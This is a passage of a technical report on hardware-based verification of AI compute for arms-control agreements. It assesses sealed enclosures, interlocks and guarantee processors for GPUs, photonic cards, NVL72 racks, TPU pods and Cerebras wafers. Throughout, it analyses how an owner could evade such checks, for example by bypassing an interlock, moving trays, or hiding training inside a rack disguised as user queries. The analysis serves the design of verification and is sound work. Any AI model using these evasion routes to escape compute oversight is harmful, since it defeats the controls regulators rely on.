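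Measurement relies on small manufacturing differences between dies of the same design, such as in power draw and maximum speed. The guarantee processor could record these at the factory, then regularly give the die a test calculation and withhold its signature if the current or response time didn't match. Petrie and Aarne propose measuring power to identify workloads, which is a different task from telling apart dies of the same model.

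A fingerprint has to tolerate changes in temperature and years of ageing. At a site with 100,000 accelerators, a daily test that wrongly rejected a genuine die once in 100,000 attempts would raise one false alarm a day. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a single bad attestation signal can wrongly condemn hardware worth millions. But a looser test makes substitution easier. If one die in 1,000 resembled the original closely enough to pass, an owner with 10,000 spare dies would have about ten substitutes.

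A fingerprint also shows only that the die is present. The owner could leave the die in place to pass the tests and do the forbidden work on another accelerator. If the die is removed, it will run just as well elsewhere.

In binding by position, the die can reach the outside only through an interlock. *TeeM3* (Asmussen, Haas and colleagues, 2026) applies this inside a single chip intended for robots, cars and medical devices. A small unit between each core or accelerator and the chip's internal network blocks all communication by default. Once the system has set up the permitted connections, they can be locked so that even the operating system can't change them. The accelerator needs no security features of its own. The FPGA prototype included two accelerators.

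An owner would need specialised equipment to reroute the wires inside a chip, but wires on a board are far easier to reach, so an interlock's position on the board gives little protection without an enclosure. Asmussen and colleagues exclude physical attacks unless the chip also encrypts its memory traffic. In most modern accelerators, the fast memory shares a package with the compute die, so an interlock on the board can control only the package's external connections, not access to that memory. An owner who moves the package to a board without an interlock gets the memory too.

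### An older GPU on a PCIe card

Nvidia's Tesla M40, a GPU from 2015, is a useful test case because it plugs into a standard PCIe slot, it predates the security features that arrived with Hopper, and researchers have already put it behind a security controller. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (2019) describes HETEE, whose prototype used a PCIe switch to connect four M40s, a server's CPU, and an FPGA that served as the security controller. *T-Edge* (2024) describes the full HETEE design as a rack-scale server built from off-the-shelf accelerators in a tamper-resistant chassis with intrusion detection. The paper also lists the links between the chips as a possible target for physical attack.

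The M40 meets the fit condition. It draws up to 250 watts, and an opening of about 70 square centimetres lets through enough air to remove that heat if the air moves at 2 metres a second and warms by 15 °C. The enclosure also has to surround the slot and the interlock, because anyone can unplug a PCIe card in seconds.

It also meets the throughput condition. All its data travels over PCIe, at about 16 gigabytes a second in each direction, half of what ITX's encryption engines could handle.

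An interlock could log the programs, data and results, since they all cross the PCIe connection, but it would need to decode Nvidia's commands to work out what the card was doing. HETEE handles this by running the accelerator's software on the security controller, including Nvidia's driver, its CUDA library and the TensorFlow framework. A guarantee processor that did the same would contain a lot of software, some of it closed-source, and would be much harder to audit. If the driver stayed on the server, the guarantee processor could be simpler, but it might be able to record little more than power use and the amount of data transferred.

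Only the enclosure can bind the M40 to the board. The card stores its own firmware and its driver is freely available, so the guarantee processor cannot disable the card by withholding something it needs. Inspections could deter a covert owner from moving the card, but an overt owner could plug it into another server. The M40 therefore fails the binding condition against an overt owner unless the enclosure destroys the card before it is removed.

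### A photonic card

A photonic accelerator calculates with light, for example by making it interfere with itself in adjustable components. The German company Q.ANT sells a photonic processor on a PCIe card. The assessment below covers a generic card of this kind and assumes that it has no key of its own.

The card could use the same type of interlock as the M40 and would meet the throughput condition for the same reason, provided that PCIe was its only data connection. It is less certain that the enclosure would suit the card, because optical components tend to drift with temperature. Trapped heat could make the card less accurate long before it damaged anything.

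Visibility is again partial. Light-based calculations are analog, meaning they represent numbers as continuous physical quantities and give slightly different answers each time. A guarantee processor that recomputes a sample of results therefore has to accept answers within a range. Suppose this range covers 5% of all possible answers, and the answers are spread evenly. An unrelated calculation would pass one check 5% of the time, but would pass five independent checks only about three times in ten million. Noise is therefore unlikely to hide an entirely different job, but it could hide small changes to the permitted one. A limit expressed in floating-point operations would also need a conversion rule, because the card doesn't perform its analog multiplications in floating point.

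Binding through calibration looks more promising here than on a digital chip. In one common photonic design, a grid of optical components acts on *n* light signals and has up to *n*² adjustable settings, or 4,096 for 64 signals. Each die needs its own values because of manufacturing differences, and a die with the wrong values would give wrong results instead of just running more slowly. The guarantee processor could store the values and load them whenever the card starts.

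A card whose components drift probably has to recalibrate itself in normal use, and if its own electronics can do this from scratch, an owner doesn't need the stored values. At 10 milliseconds per setting, measuring all 4,096 would take about 41 seconds. The maker could instead run the calibration routine only on the guarantee processor, which would also control the lasers and the circuits that convert digital numbers into light and back. A die removed from the board would then be useless until the owner had built replacement electronics and worked out how to calibrate it. The card would come close to meeting the binding condition, but only if its maker cooperated and only until somebody leaked the routine.

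## One boundary around a rack that works as a single machine

The Tesla M40 is a complete accelerator on one card. In Nvidia's NVL72 racks, 72 GPUs exchange data so quickly over NVLink that software can treat them as one accelerator, so the rack is an obvious place to draw the boundary. The first NVL72 racks used Blackwell GPUs. The current generation, Vera Rubin, combines Rubin GPUs with Nvidia's Vera CPUs.

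Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design and deploy because they don't have to fit tightly around a particular accelerator. Matching a standard such as MGX, the open rack design that the NVL72 follows, would also help. Nvidia kept the same rack footprint for Vera Rubin, so an enclosure built for a Blackwell rack might need few changes for its successor. It might not fit AMD's Helios rack, which according to VentureBeat follows a different standard, Meta's Open Rack Wide.

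### What passes through the wall

A Vera Rubin rack holds nine trays of NVLink switches and 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two CPUs. An enclosure around it has to let through power, coolant, network traffic and management traffic.

By Nvidia's specifications, a 100-megawatt data centre holds 40,000 Rubin GPUs. One rack's share of that power is about 180 kilowatts, which includes cooling and other site overheads, so the rack itself draws less. Removing 180 kilowatts of heat with water that warms by 15 °C would take about three litres a second, which needs a pipe 6 centimetres wide if the water flows at 1 metre a second. An opening that size would need either a porous barrier inside it or a closed coolant loop. The water arrives at 45 °C, so the enclosure's sensors also have to stay reliable in constant heat.

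The network needs many more openings. Each GPU has two 800-gigabit connections to the scale-out network. Each compute tray also has a BlueField-4, a separate processor for networking, storage and security, with another 800-gigabit connection. That makes 162 connections for the rack. The interlock has to cover all of them, because an owner needs only one uncovered connection to bypass it.

Management traffic is tiny by comparison but harder to police. Operators use it to update firmware, watch for leaks and read statistics from the NVLink switches. Anyone who can replace the firmware can change what the rack reports, so management commands also have to go through the guarantee processor.

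### How much is left to encrypt

Nvidia quotes NVLink speeds as the total of both directions but network speeds for one direction. The table uses the two-way total for both. Its last two rows apply Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 75 operations per byte and give the number of H100s, running at full speed, that the work would require.

| | Blackwell NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink traffic inside the rack (terabytes per second) | 130 | 216 |
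| Network traffic across the boundary (terabytes per second) | 14.4 | 32.4 |
| Work to encrypt the NVLink traffic (H100s) | 4.9 | 8.2 |
| Work to encrypt the network traffic (H100s) | 0.5 | 1.2 |

The Blackwell NVLink figure comes from VentureBeat, and the Blackwell network figure counts only the cards that serve the GPUs. Nvidia announced 260 terabytes per second of NVLink traffic for Vera Rubin, but its product page now lists 216.

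In a Vera Rubin rack, NVLink can therefore carry almost seven times as much data as the connections that leave the rack. Encrypting the NVLink traffic would take about 1.3% of the rack's 8-bit computing power, compared with 0.2% for the traffic that leaves the rack. As with the H100, these percentages are only a rough guide to the size of dedicated encryption hardware. The rack already has some of that hardware. Nvidia says its ConnectX-9 network cards have built-in encryption engines and BlueField-4 can encrypt data in transit at 800 gigabits a second. A rack boundary should meet the throughput condition if the guarantee processor can control the keys these engines use.

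A boundary around each tray would keep much less traffic inside than one around the rack. GPUs in the same tray reach one another through the switch trays, so all their NVLink traffic would leave the tray, just as it would leave an enclosure around a single GPU. The only large flow that would stay inside the trays is the traffic between the rack's CPUs and GPUs, which can reach 65 terabytes per second. About 248 terabytes per second, including network traffic, would cross the tray boundaries, and moving the boundary out to the rack would cut that by 87%.

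Sealing the whole rack also lets the switches keep doing arithmetic as they do now. NVLink switches can add up numbers from many GPUs as the data passes through, and Nvidia says this can halve the traffic for a common operation in training. If each tray encrypted its data instead, the switches would need guarantee processors too.

### What a processor at the edge can vouch for

The drawback of the 87% saving is that a guarantee processor at the edge of the rack can no longer monitor traffic between the GPUs inside, and that traffic shows how they divide up a job.

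The processor can still reliably report cluster membership. It controls the keys for every connection that leaves the rack, so it can identify which other racks can read the data and block connections that would make a cluster too large. It can also report how much data left the rack, and when.

A limit on computation still partly works too, because a rack has a maximum speed. An isolated Vera Rubin rack can perform at most 1.26 × 10^18 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, so at that precision it would need about two and a half years to reach a limit of 10^26 operations, whatever its owner runs on it. In 4-bit arithmetic it would need 15 months. But a hundred racks working together would need only nine days at 8 bits. A claim to have stayed under the limit therefore depends on knowing which racks worked together, and the processor has that information.

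For clusters of racks, the flexHEG counting method could give each rack a single entry and assume that it always ran at full speed. The count would then never be too low, but it would often be far too high. If a rack ran at 40% of its peak, the method would count two and a half times the computation it actually did against the owner's limit. This error would stop a lot of permitted work unless the limit was generous enough to allow for it.

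It is much harder to establish what the owner trained inside the rack. The rack has 20.7 terabytes of fast GPU memory. A common way of training needs about 16 bytes for each of a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), so the rack could hold about 1.3 trillion parameters, less the space needed for intermediate results. Suppose the owner declares that a rack only answers users' questions, then sets aside eight of its 72 GPUs to adapt a model for a forbidden purpose. The training data could arrive disguised as questions, and none of the training traffic would cross the boundary. The rack's maximum output of answers would fall by about 11%, but a small drop in demand could reduce the number of answers by the same amount.

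A developer couldn't hide the largest training runs inside a single rack. Nvidia estimates that training a model of 10 trillion parameters in a month takes 16,000 Rubin GPUs, or about 222 racks, and these must exchange updates constantly. A processor at the edge of each rack could use the timing and size of the updates to detect training and estimate the model's size. It would not detect how many examples each rack processed between updates, so the amount of computation would remain uncertain.

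A power meter outside the rack would not fill the gap, because it would measure the total energy but miss much of the pattern that could distinguish one kind of work from another. GPUs that train together draw more power while they calculate and less while they communicate, but Vera Rubin racks store energy to flatten these swings, with about six times the buffer of the previous Blackwell Ultra racks. Nvidia's software can also add work to keep power draw from falling too low.

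The guarantee processor can be inside the enclosure instead of at its edge. A rack-sized enclosure protects the wiring inside it, so designers could put a small processor in every tray to read GPU memory or power without encrypting NVLink. Statistics from the NVLink switches would show how much data each GPU had sent, but not what the data contained. This recovers a good deal of visibility but gives up some of the simplicity that made a large enclosure attractive, since the tray processors would need adapting to each new tray. The switch statistics would also be only as trustworthy as Nvidia's chips.

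### When a part fails behind the seal

If each of the 72 accelerators in a sealed rack has a probability *f* of failing within a year, the chance of at least one failure in that year is 1 − (1 − *f*)^72. At *f* = 2%, that is 77%.

Meta's Llama 3 training run, which Petrie and Aarne cite in their 2025 report, gives some idea of a realistic rate. It had the equivalent of about 20 interruptions a year for every 100 H100s. Many of these interruptions would have needed only a restart. If one in ten required a technician to replace a GPU, *f* would be 2%, and if half did, it would be 10%. Those GPUs were an older model, and the rate for a liquid-cooled rack could be higher or lower.

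| Yearly failure rate | Chance of a failure in a rack of 72 within a year | Chance of a failure in a tray of four within a year | Average capacity lost over four years if nobody opens the rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 77% | 8% | 4% |
| 5% | 98% | 19% | 10% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | 34% | 18% |

These figures cover only GPUs. Nvidia counts 1,296 of its own chips and memory chips in a Vera Rubin rack. If each had a 0.1% chance of failing in a year, the chance of at least one failure would be 73%.

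One answer is to leave failed parts where they are. Petrie and Aarne compare this to solid-state drives, which contain spare memory to replace regions that wear out. They expect it to be easier in a rack like the NVL72, where every GPU connects to central switches, so the rest can keep working if one fails. Nvidia says the rack can run with some trays missing and route traffic around a switch that goes offline. To keep 72 GPUs working for four years with 95% confidence, an owner would need about 11 spares at a 2% annual failure rate and about 51 at 10%, assuming the spares fail as often as the other GPUs.

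It would be cheaper to start with 72 and accept a gradual decline, as in the last column. Petrie and Aarne suggest that AI developers might tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% with high-level support. By that standard, a 4% loss of capacity is acceptable for regulation, while an 18% loss would need something like an important treaty to justify it. But some faults, such as a coolant leak, may threaten the whole rack, and an owner would not leave one unrepaired for four years to preserve a seal.

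Inspectors could instead supervise each repair and reseal the rack afterwards. At a 2% annual failure rate, a site with 100,000 accelerators would need about 2,000 openings a year. If the owner let failures build up and opened each rack every two years, the site would need only about 700 planned openings a year, about two a day, and would lose an average of only 2% of its capacity. Each opening would still expose all 72 accelerators in the rack, or about 50,000 over a year. An inspector watching one technician replace a faulty GPU could easily miss what a second technician does two trays down.

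A boundary around each tray suits repairs best. Vera Rubin's trays have no internal cables or hoses, and technicians can exchange them while the rest of the rack keeps working. They could swap a faulty sealed tray for a sealed replacement and send the faulty one to a supervised workshop. There would still be about 2,000 repairs a year, but they would expose only about 8,000 accelerators, all in a place that inspectors control. The difficulty is that all NVLink traffic crosses the tray boundary.

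The two boundaries could be combined. Sealed trays would protect the GPUs during repairs, and a sealed rack around them would protect the NVLink wiring while the machine runs. An inspector attending a repair would then only need to check the seals on the trays and look for new devices on the wiring, which seems manageable.

Trays that are easy to exchange also help an overt adversary. An owner who has abandoned an agreement could cut open the rack, pull out 18 working trays and slide them into an ordinary rack. The owner might not even need to move the trays, since bypassing the guarantee processor at the edge would leave the whole machine working. The NVL72 therefore fails the binding condition against an overt owner, unless the enclosure destroys the GPUs or the GPUs disable themselves.

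### Nvidia's own protection for the whole rack

Rubin GPUs do have their own security features. Nvidia's confidential computing hides a customer's model and data from whoever runs the machine, and its coverage has grown with each generation. On Hopper GPUs, the multi-GPU mode left NVLink unencrypted. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could compromise that traffic but adds that the equipment to decode it may be hard to obtain. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes NVLink encryption on Blackwell servers for up to eight GPUs. Vera Rubin extends the protected area to all 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in the rack and encrypts the links between them.

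Nvidia says that a protected machine reaches up to 98% of the performance of an unprotected one. In its published test, a server with Blackwell Ultra GPUs ran a large language model to answer requests. Protection reduced output by 1% to 7.5%, depending on the length and number of requests. The test did not cover a Vera Rubin rack or training, in which GPUs exchange far more data.

If these results carry over, the rack's own encryption could solve the main problem with sealed trays, because NVLink traffic would leave each tray already encrypted. But the guarantee processor would not hold the keys. It could confirm that the wiring was protected but could not read the traffic, so a tray boundary would provide no extra visibility unless Nvidia gave the processor access.

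The protection depends on trusting Nvidia at every step. Nvidia fuses a private key into each GPU during manufacture. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Nvidia also supplies the reference values for checking the machine's signed measurements, even at sites with no outside connection. A cloud customer who buys Nvidia's chips probably trusts it that much already, but a rival state would have to trust that an American company had not kept a copy of a key or signed a second version of the firmware.

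Like Graphcore's ITX, confidential computing protects the customer from whoever runs the data centre. But in an arms-control agreement, the developer who runs the software is the one under suspicion. Nvidia now offers a version that lets an AI company control and verify the machine itself and shuts out the infrastructure provider. This protects a valuable model, but it could equally hide one that the agreement forbids.

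An inspector could still use the signed measurements. The agreement could require racks to load approved software that records every training run, and the GPUs' signatures would make the record difficult to fake. Petrie and Aarne point out that a developer could run different software on the same hardware at another time. Inspectors would have to account for every hour when a rack was not running the approved software.

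The signatures also have to come from the right machine. In the abstract for a conference talk, the Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) say it is challenging to check dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one trusted system. They want to bind the parts together to prevent substitution and relay attacks. In a relay attack, a device passes the inspector's question to a genuine device elsewhere and returns its answer. An enclosure would help prevent this because it controls every connection through which a question could leave the rack.

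Nvidia's claims about physical attacks are narrower than its claims about software. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that encrypting the PCIe link guards it against physical attacks. But Petrie and Aarne noted in April 2025 that Nvidia did not claim to resist sophisticated physical tampering. Nvidia names other tenants and the cloud provider as the threats in its description of Vera Rubin's protection. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, a set of unofficial technical notes, lists opening the chip package and probing the memory inside as out of scope. It also says that data in the GPU's protected memory is unencrypted because the cores have to work on it.

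Encryption protects the wires between chips, and an enclosure makes the chips harder to reach, so the two complement each other. Traffic that leaves the rack may need a third layer of protection. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, which covers Hopper and Blackwell, says that applications must set up their own secure connections to one another.

The check on firmware signatures could do more for binding than for visibility. Nvidia could issue firmware that stops the GPU unless it regularly receives permission from the guarantee processor. This firmware could be public, unlike the firmware for a die without security, because the GPU would reject any altered version. The GPU would also have to reject older versions that Nvidia signed before it added the permission requirement. An owner could still attack the signature check with a voltage glitch, but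 moving a tray to another rack would no longer be enough to run its GPUs without permission. Of the arrangements considered so far, this comes closest to binding a digital accelerator without destroying it, but it depends entirely on Nvidia's cooperation.

### Machines that span many racks

Some systems that work as a single machine span several racks. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend accelerators in 12 racks through switches in four more racks. Google connects its TPUs in a three-dimensional grid. A rack typically holds 64 TPUs, arranged as a cube four chips wide, and a pod of the Ironwood generation can have 9,216 chips in 144 racks.

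A boundary around a rack of 64 TPUs cuts across the scale-up links that run over optical fibre to other racks. The TPUs form a cube, and each has links to six neighbours, which makes 384 link ends. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 chips, so 96 link ends point out of the cube. A quarter of the scale-up capacity therefore crosses the boundary, compared with none in an NVL72. The guarantee processor at the edge can observe more traffic than it could in an NVL72, and has more to encrypt. That traffic may not be representative, because the developer decides how to spread a model across the grid and can keep the most revealing exchanges inside a rack.

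In CloudMatrix, each accelerator shares its rack with 31 others and can communicate with 352 in other racks. If it communicated equally with all 383, 92% of its scale-up traffic would leave the rack. A boundary around the rack would then let the guarantee processor observe nearly as much traffic as separate enclosures would, and would require nearly as much encryption.

Enclosing the whole machine would remove this burden but would make repairs much more frequent. At a 2% yearly failure rate, CloudMatrix would have about eight failed accelerators a year and a full Ironwood pod about 184, or one every two days.

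Leaving failures in place is also harder for a TPU pod. Petrie and Aarne warn that one failed device in a grid causes routing problems, because other chips send data through it. Google's optical switches can replace a whole rack with a spare, so an operator could seal each rack and treat it as the unit of repair. But a rack of 64 chips has a 73% chance of at least one failure within a year. If every such rack had to leave the grid, about 105 of the pod's 144 racks would need repair or replacement in the first year. An NVL72 with the same failure rate would lose one or two GPUs in that time and keep working.

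## Enclosing a wafer-scale engine

Chip factories print dozens of dies on each silicon wafer and then cut them apart. Cerebras leaves the wafer whole and sells it as a single processor, the Wafer-Scale Engine. Work that an NVL72 spreads over many GPUs can stay on one piece of silicon, which leaves fewer links for an enclosure to protect but also less traffic for a guarantee processor to observe.

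In its stock-market prospectus, Cerebras (2026) gives the wafer's area as 46,225 square millimetres, 58 times that of one of the two dies in Nvidia's B200. The wafer holds 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of memory. The older CS-3 system houses one wafer in a chassis. Its successor, the CS-4, which Cerebras (2026) announced in August, is a rack of three wafers of the same design running at twice the clock speed.

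Xie, Shan and Chu (2026) estimate in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* that the new rack draws 125 to 135 kilowatts. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* reports a similar estimate from The Register of 120 to 140 kilowatts.

| | CS-3 | CS-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | One per chassis | Three per rack |
| Power per wafer (kilowatts) | 23 | 42–45 |
| On-wafer memory (gigabytes) | 44 | 44 |
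| Memory bandwidth per wafer (terabytes per second) | 21,000 | 43,200 |
| Network bandwidth per wafer, each way (terabits per second) | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Cooling | Closed water loop inside the chassis | Liquid, with pumps and heat exchangers outside the rack |

### A box that already surrounds the processor

Cerebras houses each CS-4 wafer in a removable unit it calls a backpack, which also contains power converters, liquid cooling, network modules and control electronics. The backpack plugs into power supplies in the front half of the rack. A sealed version would need openings for power, coolant and a modest number of network links, whereas a Vera Rubin rack has 162 network connections.

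The barrier could hardly go closer to the silicon, because power enters through one face of the wafer, heat leaves through the other, and network modules attach to the top and bottom edges. According to Cerebras' *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster*, the power delivery is only half a millimetre from the processor. A CS-4 wafer gives off up to about one watt of heat per square millimetre, somewhat more than a B200. Half a millimetre of alumina between the wafer and the cold plate would add about 20 °C, by the conduction formula used for the B200.

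An enclosure around the whole backpack avoids this problem, but the coolant has to pass through its wall. Removing 45 kilowatts takes about 0.7 litres of water a second if the water warms by 15 °C. A pipe 3 centimetres wide can carry that flow at 1 metre a second. The CS-3 is closer to the more secure closed-loop design. Cerebras' *CS-3 System* describes an internal water loop, with redundant cooling and power units that technicians can replace while the machine runs. A seal would have to leave those units accessible without exposing the wafer.

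A wafer this large always has flaws, so Cerebras builds in spare blocks, shuts down the flawed ones and routes data around them. The prospectus describes this as a way to get usable wafers from the factory. If the system can do the same for cores that fail later, each failure disables only about a millionth of the wafer and nobody has to break the seal. The same amount of silicon in separate chips would be about 29 B200s. If each chip had a 2% chance of failing per year, there would be a 44% chance of at least one failure within a year.

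Redundant cores don't protect against a leaking joint or a dead power converter, either of which could take the whole wafer out of service. Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras is still working on error recovery and on making wafers easier to swap in the field. The CS-4's network modules can be upgraded in the field, but if they were sealed in, each upgrade would need a supervised opening. Even so, a sealed backpack is a convenient unit of repair, which technicians could exchange as they would a sealed tray. The wafer therefore meets the fit condition more easily than an NVL72 does.

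### Less to encrypt than on one H100

The H100's NVLink bandwidth of 900 gigabytes a second is the total for both directions, so the comparison below also uses two-way totals for the wafers. It uses Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 75 operations per byte.

| Traffic | Gigabytes per second | Encryption operations per second | Share of an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS-3 network links | 300 | 2.25 × 10^13 | 1.1% |
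| CS-4 network links, one wafer | 600 | 4.5 × 10^13 | 2.3% |
| H100 NVLink | 900 | 6.75 × 10^13 | 3.4% |

A CS-4 wafer thus needs only two-thirds as much encryption as one H100's NVLink connections. Encrypting the wafer's external traffic takes about 0.2% as many operations per second as the wafer can perform in dense 16-bit arithmetic, which The Next Web reports as 25 petaflops (25 × 10^15 operations per second). Cerebras advertises 250 petaflops, but that speed applies only when the wafer can skip most multiplications because they involve zeros. Traffic between the cores and memory is 72,000 times the external traffic and would take about 1,600 H100s to encrypt, but it doesn't need encryption because it never leaves the silicon.

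The interlock also has an obvious place on the CS-4, in the FPGA card that translates the wafer's own communication protocol into standard Ethernet. If the card has room, engineers might be able to add encryption and logging to it without changing the wafer. The interlock would also have to cover the CS-4's new direct links, which connect wafers without a switch.

Delay matters more than bandwidth here, because customers buy these machines for fast answers. Cerebras says the delay between directly linked wafers is about two microseconds. Xie and colleagues estimate that a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, serving 256 requests at once, needs about 40 wafers. If encryption added 0.2 microseconds at each step between wafers, each token (a word or part of a word) would take about 8 microseconds longer. At 1,000 tokens a second for each user, that is a slowdown of less than 1%, which appears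 to meet the throughput condition comfortably.

### Weights that stream through the wafer

During training, Cerebras stores the model's weights outside the wafer. *Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models on the Cerebras Wafer Scale Engine* (2024) describes the process on the older CS-2. A separate memory unit called MemoryX sends the weights to the wafer one layer at a time. The wafer calculates the gradients, which indicate how each weight should change, and sends them back to MemoryX, which updates the weights.

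Several wafers can share a job through another unit, SwarmX, which copies the weights to every wafer and adds up the gradients they send back. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023) reports training an Arabic language model this way on 16 CS-2 systems.

A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, more than four times the wafer's memory, so MemoryX has to stream the weights again for every training step. Streaming them takes at least 1.3 seconds on a CS-3. An interlock on the wafer's links could be used to determine the model's size from the volume of weights and to count the steps the wafer has performed from the returning gradients. Wafers on the same job receive identical weights, so their interlocks could identify one another by comparing fingerprints of the stream.

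As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training data. The number of tokens is the hardest to verify, because text is tiny compared with the weights and an owner could disguise it. But the guarantee processor can calculate an upper limit on the number of tokens from the wafer's maximum speed and the time each step took.

The programs also arrive over the network. *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* (2026) explains that a separate host computer controls all data transfers and program launches on a CS-3 over Ethernet. An interlock on a Cerebras system would therefore come closer to the full flexHEG version than one built from a GPU server's network card, if it also covered any separate management port. The guarantee processor could also check a fingerprint of the compiled program, as with Graphcore's IPU.

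### Models that stay on the wafer

None of this helps much when the model is small enough to stay on the wafer. *Exploring Sparse Matrix Multiplication Kernels on the Cerebras CS-3* (2026) notes that data, once loaded, can stay in the cores' memory for the whole computation. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a 2.5-billion-parameter model takes 40 of the wafer's 44 gigabytes of memory.

At full dense speed, a CS-4 wafer could train that model on about 1.7 million tokens a second. At four bytes each, the tokens would use 0.002% of the incoming bandwidth. The owner could send out the finished five-gigabyte model in a sixtieth of a second. As with an NVL72, the owner could disguise the training data as users' questions.

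How serious this is depends on the rule. One wafer at that speed would need about 127 years to perform 10^26 operations, so a wafer working alone couldn't practically break a cap on very large training runs. A ban on training small models for some dangerous purpose would be much harder to verify.

The same blind spot exists in ordinary use, when the machines answer users' requests. Cerebras divides a large model's layers among many wafers and leaves them there, so the weights cross each wafer's boundary once, and afterwards only intermediate results pass between wafers. A guarantee processor could record a fingerprint of the weights as they load, but it couldn't detect later changes by the owner.

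One remedy would be to cut the wafer's power periodically, which clears its memory, and then reload the approved weights. Transferring 44 gigabytes takes about 0.15 seconds on a CS-4, although restarting would take longer. An owner secretly training a model would have to move up to 40 gigabytes of unfinished work out before every reset and back in afterwards. That much data would be harder to disguise as answers to users, though the owner might still be able to hide it among the intermediate results.

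The CS-4 can also split the work on a request with another company's hardware. An AMD or Amazon accelerator processes the user's question and passes the result to the wafer, which generates the answer. Counting operations only on the wafer would miss the first stage. To cover the whole job, both machines would need interlocks that kept compatible logs.

### Where to put the weight store

MemoryX and SwarmX both calculate with the data they receive, so they cannot work on gradients they are unable to decrypt. If they stay outside the enclosure, the owner can read the model and replace its weights between steps. An owner could then insert a heavily trained model and claim that the run had started from nothing. There are three places to put the store:

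| Position of MemoryX | What crosses the boundary around the wafers | What a checker could claim | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside any enclosure | Weights and gradients that the owner can read | The size of the model, the number of steps and a limit on the operations | Where the weights came from and who has copies |
| In one enclosure with the wafers | Training data and the finished model | A limit on the operations of the whole cluster | The size of the model and number of steps, unless processors inside report them |
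| In its own enclosure, with a guarantee processor | Encrypted weights and gradients | The model's size, number of steps and history since training began | Other work that fits in the wafers' own memory |

If MemoryX stays outside the enclosure, a guarantee processor could track a few thousand randomly chosen weights and recalculate their updates. This would make large substitutions difficult to hide, but the processors on different wafers would have to pool their gradients, and the owner could still copy the model.

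A shared enclosure protects the model's history, but its larger boundary hides more of the work, as with an NVL72. The enclosure could also become very large, since Cerebras offers up to 1.2 petabytes of external memory and clusters of up to 2,048 CS-3s.

Sealing MemoryX separately seems best for training. Every weight update passes through it, so its guarantee processor could keep one continuous log for each model, whereas a GPU cluster has no single place to keep such a log. MemoryX consists of conventional memory and processors and should be easier to enclose than a wafer. SwarmX would also need its own enclosure and guarantee processor. When the system is answering users' requests, the weights are already on the wafers, so recording them as they are loaded matters more than sealing MemoryX. The CS-4 announcement concentrates on answering requests and doesn't mention MemoryX.

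### Who could run a wafer outside its enclosure

Few organisations could power and cool a bare wafer. Supplying 45 kilowatts at roughly one volt takes about 45,000 amperes, which must be spread evenly across a thin sheet of silicon that expands as it warms and can crack. Cerebras had to develop its own materials and packaging methods to prevent cracking. It does the final packaging itself in Sunnyvale, while outside companies make the cooling assemblies and power modules and put the systems together. A smuggler probably could not reproduce this work, but a state might eventually do so, especially with help from former employees or suppliers.

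However, it would be enough for an owner to cut open the enclosure, leave the wafer in its package and the power and cooling in place, and bypass the interlock. If the guarantee processor sits on the Ethernet side of the network module, the owner only has to reconnect some cables. If it is part of the module that translates the wafer's protocol, the owner needs a replacement, which could come from an unsealed CS-4. A leaked copy of the FPGA's configuration would make a replacement easier to build.

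The wafer's flaws might tie it more strongly to the guarantee processor. Each wafer has a different pattern of unusable cores, and the system needs a map of which ones to avoid. If the system loads this map at start-up, the guarantee processor could hold the only copy. A swapped wafer could then be detected because its unusable cores wouldn't match the map. However, an owner with the right test software could rebuild the map, and Cerebras may already store it permanently on the wafer.

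Cerebras's product pages for the CS-3 and CS-4 mention no secure boot, attestation or encrypted links. The company's prospectus lists security among the functions of its cluster-management software but gives no details. Cerebras may have such features without advertising them.

Without a check inside the wafer, an overt owner could keep using it after a break-in unless the enclosure destroyed it first. Redundancy makes the wafer harder to destroy, because it might still be useful after losing a few thousand of its 900,000 cores. The enclosure would have to damage most of the wafer or the circuits that all the cores depend on. The wafer therefore fails the binding condition against an overt owner, even though its packaging would prevent most attempts to move the silicon elsewhere.

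### A small fleet of very large processors

In May 2026 Cerebras reported more than 100 exaflops of deployed computing. At the CS-3's advertised peak of 125 petaflops, that is equivalent to about 800 wafers. Its data centres were in California, Oklahoma and Canada, and its customers with systems on their own premises included national laboratories and the US Department of Defense.

Much larger orders are under way. OpenAI has agreed to buy 750 megawatts of capacity from Cerebras over three years, and deliveries began in January 2026. That would power around 17,000 wafers if all of it went to CS-4 racks, and fewer after allowing for cooling and other overheads. Amazon has signed a binding term sheet to install Cerebras systems in its data centres, and Cerebras has announced a 165-megawatt site in Finland with Compute Nordic.

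A small fleet makes it easier to inspect every seal but harder to rely on destructive sampling. If an owner had 800 wafers and had altered eight, inspectors would need to take apart about 250 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the altered ones. That would destroy nearly a third of the fleet, so they would have to depend on X-rays, supervised repairs and other checks that leave the wafer working.

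## Optical links that cross the enclosure

Data that leaves a rack usually travels over optical fibre, whether the rack holds 72 GPUs or three wafers. An interlock can log or encrypt that data only while it is in electrical form, so it matters where the hardware converts electrical signals into light. In most data centres, a removable module on the front of the server or switch does the conversion, and almost anyone can replace it. In the newest network switches, the conversion happens inside the chip package, where only the manufacturer can change anything.

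### Moving the optics into the package

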